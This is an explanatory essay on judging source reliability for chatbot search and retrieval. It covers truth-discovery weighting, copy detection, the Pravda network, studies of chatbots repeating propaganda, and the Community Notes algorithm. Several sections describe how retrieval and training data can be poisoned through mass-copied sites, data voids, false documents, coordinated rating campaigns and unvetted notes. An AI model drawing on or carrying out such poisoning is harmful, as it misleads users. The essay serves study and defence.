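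Independent agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. In the model that Dong and colleagues use, a question with n equally likely wrong answers gives a source with accuracy p a weight of ln(n · p/(1 − p)). If n is 10, the agency has a weight of 4.50 and each post has a weight of 2.71, so two posts outvote the agency. That is reasonable when two strangers both report 14 injured, since they would rarely give the same wrong number by chance, but it is a serious mistake if one of them copied the other.

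### Accurate sites and popular sites

Dong and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of the loop to 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted from the web, such as a person's nationality, to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

The scores had almost no relation to popularity as measured by PageRank. The researchers checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. The other 15 failed for reasons such as triviality, as when a site about Hindi films mostly stated that the films were in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites the researchers also examined, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. These results show that a ranking by popularity can miss many accurate sites. They don't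 show that popular sites are usually inaccurate, because the researchers did not choose the gossip sites at random.

A program can also misread a page and attribute its own error to the source. In one example from the paper, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it. Five extraction programs of uneven quality read these pages and produce 12 votes for each country. The researchers therefore estimated the programs' errors separately from the pages' errors. A chatbot that scored accounts would need a similar safeguard. Otherwise, it might misread basketball fans' joke about Klay Thompson as an accusation of vandalism and lower the fans' scores.

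Setting the loop's starting accuracies with the help of Freebase, a database of known facts, cut the main model's error in judging claims from 0.105 to 0.054. For breaking news, a system could use older events to set the starting accuracies.

### Detecting copies

Under the broad definition in *Data Fusion* (2015), two sources count as copying if the same part of their data comes from a common source, directly or through others. Shared mistakes are the main clue to copying because, as *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains, independent sources seldom make the same mistake.

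Suppose two accounts are each right 60 per cent of the time and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If they work independently, they give the same wrong answer to 1.6 per cent of questions. If one takes 80 per cent of its answers from the other, that rises to about 32 per cent. One shared mistake multiplies the odds that one is copying the other by 20, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.5, because accurate accounts often agree without copying. For a yes-or-no question such as "Did this explosion happen?", which has only one wrong answer, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by 2.2.

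This test requires knowing which answers were mistakes. The method in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) therefore works in rounds, and in each round it re-estimates which sources copy from others, which answers are true and how accurate each source is.

According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), the test for shared mistakes fails when sources copy from a good source, because a good source makes few mistakes. Twenty accounts that always repeat the fire service would look like twenty accurate witnesses, which does little harm until the fire service gets something wrong.

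Social media makes it harder to tell whether sources are independent. Platforms record when someone uses the repost button, but not when someone downloads a clip and uploads it again. Comparing posts by meaning can catch paraphrases but, like deleting duplicates, may also discount independent witnesses. The method in *Data Fusion* assumes that two sources never copy from each other, but people on X often quote one another. A new account may also have too few posts to compare.

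If the program doesn't detect the copying, the loop makes the error worse. Suppose that, in the earlier example of three accounts, C repeats everything B says and A disagrees with them about four of the ten explosions. The program initially gives A a 20 per cent chance of being right in each dispute. After one update, that falls to 2 per cent, because the program treats the agreement between B and C as confirmation. If the program treated C as a copy, A's chance would be 50 per cent.

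The loop fails in the same way when most sources share an error without copying each other's words. If hundreds of people mistake old footage of a fireball for new, the loop raises their accuracy scores and lowers the fire service's, so their claims get more weight the next time they are fooled.

### Cross-checking sources for a language model

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brought this loop into retrieval for language models. Their system, RA-RAG, first has a model answer a set of test questions from each source's documents separately, or reply that it doesn't know. It groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a vote with equal weights. A source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winners. With N sources, its new weight is

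v = N · w − 1

and the system votes again until the weights settle. These weights rise in a straight line and do not follow the log-odds formula. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.6 gives 4.4, so two weaker sources outvote a strong one.

To answer a new question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them. In a test with 1,000 sources, stopping at four cut the text the model had to process by 99 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent.

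The researchers built their sources from three sets of general-knowledge questions, using 200 questions from each set to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased accurate Wikipedia passages and wrote false documents supporting nine wrong answers to each question. In the hardest test, reliable sources were right 90 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 10 per cent. The table shows how often Llama3-8B answered correctly on one set, Natural Questions, as the number of unreliable sources rose.

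| Method | 1 of 9 unreliable | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 25.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 45.8% | 29.4% |
| Equal votes | 74.0% | 63.4% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Votes weighted by true reliability | 74.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system given every source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. This worked because the researchers generated each source independently. The seven bad sources picked among nine wrong answers and often contradicted one another, while the two good ones agreed. The experiment included no sources that copied one another. If all seven bad sources had repeated the same falsehood, it would usually have won the first vote, and RA-RAG would then have rated those seven as reliable and the two good ones as unreliable.

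Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real claims, using Google News to find other sources. It correctly judged 94.9 per cent of one politician's claims and 93.2 per cent of another's. For 244 posts by an X account that shares breaking news, it was right 79.5 per cent of the time. This was only slightly better than calling every post true, which would have scored 73.8 per cent because 180 of the posts were true. The researchers attribute the weaker result to a lack of other sources about very recent events.

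### Letting documents argue

Another approach judges a document's claim by whether it survives criticism, without scoring the source. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) present one version, MADAM-RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. It gives each document to a separate copy of a model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another model summarises the answers and explains which seem right. The agents then receive the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

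The system can keep two answers when both are correct. If a user asks when Michael Jordan was born, it can give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and reject the 1998 date from a false document. A truth-discovery loop that assumes each question has one true answer would have to reject one of the correct years. Similarly, if two explosions happened in one city on the same night, it could reject accurate reports about one of them.

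The test used 500 ambiguous questions, each with up to two false and two irrelevant documents added. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong ones.

| Model | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gains were larger, between 15.8 and 19.2 points, on a separate test of resistance to false documents. MADAM-RAG stayed ahead as the researchers added more documents with the same false answer, but every method became less accurate. MADAM-RAG gives every copy of a claim its own agent, so six copies of the viral caption would add six agents to the debate.

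Work from 2026 has not closed this gap. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) spreads trust between related documents, but its tests use synthetic contradictions. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle disagreement, treats all documents equally. Having a model judge the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting its answers raised the score on a truthfulness test only from 85.03 to 85.19.

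### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, is a real case of mass copying. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites produce no original content and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard put their output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. If a system treated the sites as independent sources, each with an accuracy of 0.6, a claim repeated on all 150 would outweigh a contrary claim from 27 news agencies. Weighting claims by corroboration instead of likes would therefore give propagandists a reason to buy websites instead.

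A system can easily discount the Pravda network's sites when they appear under their own names, but this becomes harder once other people cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes. A claim that appears on a Pravda site and in a Wikipedia article seems to have two sources, though the article may have taken it from the site. The network's material has also reached Common Crawl, a source of training data, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

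Researchers disagree about how much this affects chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and found that only 5 per cent of 416 answers supported the falsehoods. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

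Eight per cent of the answers in the study cited a Pravda site, almost always in response to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids (topics with little reliable information) more than deliberate manipulation of the models. The two explanations overlap, since a propagandist can deliberately create a data void by inventing an event that nobody else will have written about.

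The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), also found low rates. It covered nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions, which were generated automatically from propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10 per cent of answers matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions.

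*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports a much higher figure. GDI asked only about topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of their answers. That figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent. These results are compatible with Greene and Shapiro's if the danger lies mainly in questions that few people ask.

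In one example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral answered yes in some of its eight responses and found no evidence in others. Claude repeated the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, which in effect identified the reports as a single source.

Whether sources are independent matters even when nobody contradicts a claim. A single source with an accuracy of 0.6 makes an unopposed claim 60 per cent likely, so a chatbot should call it unconfirmed. If the chatbot counts 150 copies of that source as independent, it will rate the claim as almost certainly true. Blocking known sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the sites almost disappeared from its search results, but about as many answers agreed with the false claims as before.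 With only 34 pairs of answers, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

### Before anyone can corroborate

An hour after an explosion, there is a data void even if nobody deliberately created one. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that very few observers can report first in a crisis, which makes the truth hard to estimate.

The first observers may also have no track record, so their weight depends on the accuracy that the system assumes for a new account. At 0.8, the starting value that Dong and colleagues use, the neighbour with 40 followers gets a weight of 1.39. But so does any account made this morning, and two of those would outvote a news agency. At 0.5, the neighbour and any fake accounts would all get zero weight. A system could start low and raise an account's weight as others confirm its posts, but the user will already have had an answer by then.

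Even a good estimate of sources' accuracy doesn't show whether they are independent. If three separate witnesses, each with an accuracy of 0.6, report the explosion and nobody denies it, the probability that it happened is 77 per cent. If all three have only watched the same clip, the probability may still be 60 per cent. When a chatbot can't tell whether the posts it has found are independent, it can at least tell the user that they all seem to rely on one video.

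## Weighting by agreement across opposed groups

Agreement among people is weak evidence when they make the same mistake, as people with the same politics often do. A search system could allow for this by asking people whether a post is accurate instead of counting their likes, and by giving more weight to answers that opposing groups share. Researchers use the term "bridging" for ranking items by approval from people who usually disagree.

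### Asking people about accuracy

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked two panels of 1,010 and 970 people how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted each one. The panels' trust scores, weighted equally between Democrats and Republicans, correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

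The parties still disagreed about well-known outlets. According to MIT News, Democrats gave mainstream outlets an average trust rating of 2.9 and Fox News 2.4, while Republicans gave mainstream outlets 2.3 and Fox News 3.2. Weighting the parties equally gives Fox News an average of 2.8 and mainstream outlets 2.6. The scores are probably better for identifying very bad sites than for ranking famous ones. Rand called the method promising for removing "really bad content".

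People also tended to distrust sources they had not heard of. This made the ratings more accurate overall, because most of the unfamiliar sites were poor, but it would lower the ratings of a good local news site or a neighbour with 40 followers.

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues therefore had people rate individual articles. They used 207 articles from Facebook, whose algorithms had flagged them for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, and half of these raters also saw the publisher's name.

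The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. A politically balanced group of 22 lay people who saw the publisher's name reached 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. This comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because the average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. If the crowd agreed equally well with each fact-checker, its correlation with any one of them would be about 0.57, which is still impressive for people who did no research.

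The crowd was less accurate on articles that divided the fact-checkers. Given one true article and one that was not clearly true, a group of 26 rated the true one higher 86 per cent of the time. The figure was 90 to 92 per cent for articles on which the fact-checkers all agreed and 74 to 78 per cent for the rest.

Ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article, and each took 36 seconds on average. If a platform chose the raters at random, their ratings would also be harder to manipulate than a like count, because a campaign could not send in its own accounts. Allen and colleagues suggest using the ratings to rank doubtful articles lower in a news feed, in proportion to their scores. But they warn that crowds may do worse when facts are changing quickly, such as just after an explosion.

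### How Community Notes finds agreement

A balanced panel requires raters whose politics the organisers know. Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, instead works out from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom. Members rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The program predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

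where μ is a general mean, i_u is the user's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint score by the note's. If both scores are positive or both are negative, the program expects a higher rating.

*Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains that the method comes from film recommendation systems. A film service values the product of the two scores because it estimates how well a film matches a person's taste. X estimates the match between a rater and a note to set it aside, and judges the note by i_n.

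The program does not take users' politics as an input. It fits all the numbers together so that the predicted ratings come close to the real ones, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint scores, so if a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the program attributes their ratings mostly to that viewpoint. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that the viewpoint scores line up closely with politics, with negative scores on the left and positive ones on the right.

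*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note currently needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear on a post. It must also meet other conditions. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

Suppose two members write notes under the fireball clip. Note A says, "More lies from the usual people. This is old footage." Note B says the video shows a fire in another city in 2023 and links to a news report. Eighty raters have a viewpoint score of 1, and 20 have a score of −1. The general mean is 0.2, and the raters are neither lenient nor strict.

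| | Rating from the 80 | Rating from the 20 | Average rating | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

An ordinary average puts note A first because most of the raters share its viewpoint. X's formula gives note A a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint score of 0.4, which predicts ratings of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 from the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 from the smaller one. Only note B reaches a helpfulness of 0.40. Both notes are right about the footage, so the formula favors note B here for its neutral wording and its source.

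The example leaves out the penalty, which pulls every helpfulness score towards zero. Laprevotte shows that it works like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness:

i_n = r̄ · k/(k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r̄ is their average after subtracting the other terms from each. For note B, r̄ is 0.5, so its helpfulness is 0.26 after 10 ratings and reaches 0.40 with the 36th. Needing more ratings stops a few friends from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte reconstructed the scores of 529,847 unpublished notes that had failed only on helpfulness. About a third would have passed with enough additional ratings like those they already had.

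### Tests of the notes

Some direct evidence of the notes' accuracy comes from earlier research that Laprevotte cites, in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But vaccines have plenty of published evidence about them, so notes about breaking news may be less reliable.

Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured how much notes slow the spread of posts by comparing noted posts with estimates of how the same posts would have spread without a note. According to Laprevotte, theirs is one of three studies that found that reposts fell by between 45 and 62 per cent. The effect depends heavily on timing. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reduction of about 50 per cent for notes that appear within 12 hours and less than 10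 per cent for those that appear after about 48 hours.

A late note has little effect on a post's position in an engagement ranking. Notes have historically appeared after roughly 80 per cent of a post's engagement has happened. If a note then halves the remaining 20 per cent, the post ends up with 10 per cent less engagement than it would have had.

From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker used a language model to write notes on X. It searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Members had also written 1,332 notes on the same posts. X labelled the model's notes as AI-written, and members rated them in the usual way.

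When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and the human notes 0.18. Only 13 per cent of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones, but X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. The AI notes therefore usually came later and collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

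Individual ratings also favoured the AI notes, but not equally across the political range. The estimates imply an advantage of about 0.10 points on the 0-to-1 scale for a rater with a viewpoint score of 0 or −0.5, and only about 0.01 for one with a score of 0.5. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, such as a synthetic fireball. The trial measured whether people found the notes helpful, and Li and Bakker did not have experts check them for accuracy.

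### Notes that disappear

Members can keep rating a note after it appears, and its status can change for two weeks after it is written. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 30.2 per cent of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

The number of ratings jumped by 39 per cent when a note appeared. People who had usually rated like the note's author became more favourable to it, and those who had usually rated the opposite way became less favourable. The second group supplied only 7.9 per cent of the ratings in the hours around a note's appearance. When the researchers removed that group's later ratings and reran the algorithm, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

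Chuai and colleagues therefore attribute many of the disappearances more to polarised rating than to bad notes. This is plausible, though opponents of a note may also be the first to see a real error in it. The researchers could not separate honest disagreement from organised campaigns.

The Columbia Journalism Review describes one such campaign, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note already had helpful status and lost it about a day later. The timing does not prove that the appeal was responsible. The reporters also found at least 20 similar requests from this channel or another one.

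*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested this kind of attack by running X's published code on simulated ratings. According to Laprevotte's summary, a coordinated 5 to 20 per cent of raters can suppress a helpful note. A campaign can also promote a bad note by having its accounts build up opposite viewpoint scores and then all rate the note helpful. X has added defences, including a search for groups of accounts that rate together. Simulations of the basic formula do not fully capture these defences.

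### A minute for Grok, hours for a note

Wack and Warren compared Grok with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply. Community Notes members had written no notes on 84.4 per cent of the posts, and only 968 posts (3.3 per cent) had a displayed note when the researchers collected the data months later.

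The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Only 55 posts, about 0.2 per cent of the total, had a displayed note before that first question. Even if Grok had read every displayed note, almost none of the first people to ask would have benefited.

Many of these posts needed no correction, so the low coverage is partly reasonable. But even among the posts that Grok judged false, only 7 per cent had a displayed note. X's rules also prevent a note from appearing if it says a post is accurate, so if the explosion is real and people doubt it, readers won't see a note confirming it. Members wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in the study were accurate, and X displayed none of them.

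Other samples show similar delays. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about, for any purpose, in spring 2025. Only 4.9 per cent received a note, and the notes that became visible did so a median of 21 hours after the post. In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), ISD gives a median delay of more than 15 hours for misleading posts and says the system struggles in fast-moving crises.

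X could publish notes sooner by requiring less evidence. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already published, on eight measures that include support and opposition from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X had published. For notes that both methods chose, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster.

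The extra notes were slightly worse: when X showed notes to people at random, 86 per cent of their clear verdicts on the extra notes were favourable, compared with 91 per cent for the notes X itself chose. The rule would also make some manipulation easier. If X used it alongside the present system, five established accounts could get 17.7 per cent of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0 per cent, although one account would find it harder to suppress a note. Saving an hour also helps little, because the usual delay is most of a day.

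### Why agreement can still be wrong

Agreement between opponents is good evidence when their politics would lead them to make different mistakes. Suppose the two sides judge independently, and each approves a true claim with probability 0.7. A false claim that suits one side gets that side's approval with probability 0.6 and the other's with probability 0.1. Approval from only the side it suits has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, so it barely changes the odds that the claim is false. Approval from both has a ratio of 0.06/0.49, or 0.12, which cuts those odds to about an eighth of their previous value.

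An old clip of a fireball favors neither side, though, and may fool both. If each side approves the clip with a probability of 0.6, the ratio is 0.36/0.49, or 0.73, so their agreement is weak evidence. X's formula cannot correct for this mistake. When both sides like a bad note, viewpoint does not explain the ratings, so the note gets a high helpfulness score.

The formula also gives each person only one viewpoint score, which mostly reflects politics. For the fireball, the most useful division may be between people who know the street and people who don't. A few locals who notice that the building is the wrong one would count as ordinary dissenters, however good their reasons.

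True notes can fail for the opposite reason. If one side refuses to accept a well-established fact, a note stating it will get ratings like those of note A and stay hidden. ISD suggests there may be a trade-off, since people might trust Community Notes less if it addressed controversial subjects more often.

The rules for raters may weaken the evidence further. In September 2022, the programme began scoring members on whether their ratings matched a note's final status, and new members needed a high enough score before they could write notes. This gives members a reason to rate notes as they expect others to. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent after the change. Among 1,202 people who rated notes before and after it, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from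 0.79 to 0.53.

The researchers interpret the weaker link between viewpoint and ratings as conformity, partly because longstanding members shifted more than new ones. It could also mean that people had become fairer. The researchers compared ratings before and after October 1, 2022, but according to Wack and Warren, the platform revised its rating form on October 3, which could have caused some of the difference. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting members by how consistent their ratings are after adjusting for viewpoint and leniency, so that a reliable dissenter would keep their influence.

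### Using notes in a chatbot's search

The simplest use of bridging in retrieval would be to put a displayed note beside its post in the model's context. The context would then contain the claim, the correction and usually a link to a source. Pan and colleagues found that models can ignore bare credibility labels, but a note also gives reasons, which may be harder to ignore.

A search could also rank noted posts lower. In the earlier example with X's formula, the viral false post scored 1.17 and the correction 0.68, so halving the score of any post with a note would put the correction first. But for a user who asks about that very clip, the noted post may be the best result, because its note answers the question. Lowering the post could remove the note along with the false claim. It would make more sense to lower a noted post only if the search tool can't pass the note on.

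A missing note should count as very weak evidence that a post is true. Wack and Warren found displayed notes on 7.0 per cent of the posts that Grok classified as false and 1.6 per cent of those it classified as true. If those classifications were correct, a displayed note would multiply the odds that a post is false by about 4.4, while a missing note would lower them by only about 5 per cent.

Notes that X has not yet published could help sooner. Of the 4,565 posts in the study that ever received a note, 45.5 per cent had their first one before anybody asked Grok. That is about 7 per cent of all the posts, whereas only 0.2 per cent had a published note by then. The unpublished notes also include those that call a post accurate. But nobody has vetted them, and anyone who meets the programme's entry requirements can write one. A chatbot would have to treat them as claims to check, because propagandists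 could otherwise use them to put false information directly into its context.

X could also apply the formula to posts, ranking them by likes from people who usually disagree with each other. This would be harder than ranking notes, because users can't express disagreement through likes and don't necessarily like a post because they think it's accurate.

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these methods makes a chatbot's answers more accurate. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok's replies could refer to existing notes or include them, but did not test this. *GitSearch* (2026) comes close. It gives a model a post and its unpublished notes, has the model identify what information is missing, and then searches for that information, but it does this to write a better note rather than to answer a user's question.

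Outsiders could run much of the missing experiment, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7 per cent of notes. A team could therefore reconstruct which notes existed when somebody asked about a post. It could then give one model the same posts with no notes, with only the displayed notes, and with all the notes, and compare the answers with what later turned out to be true.
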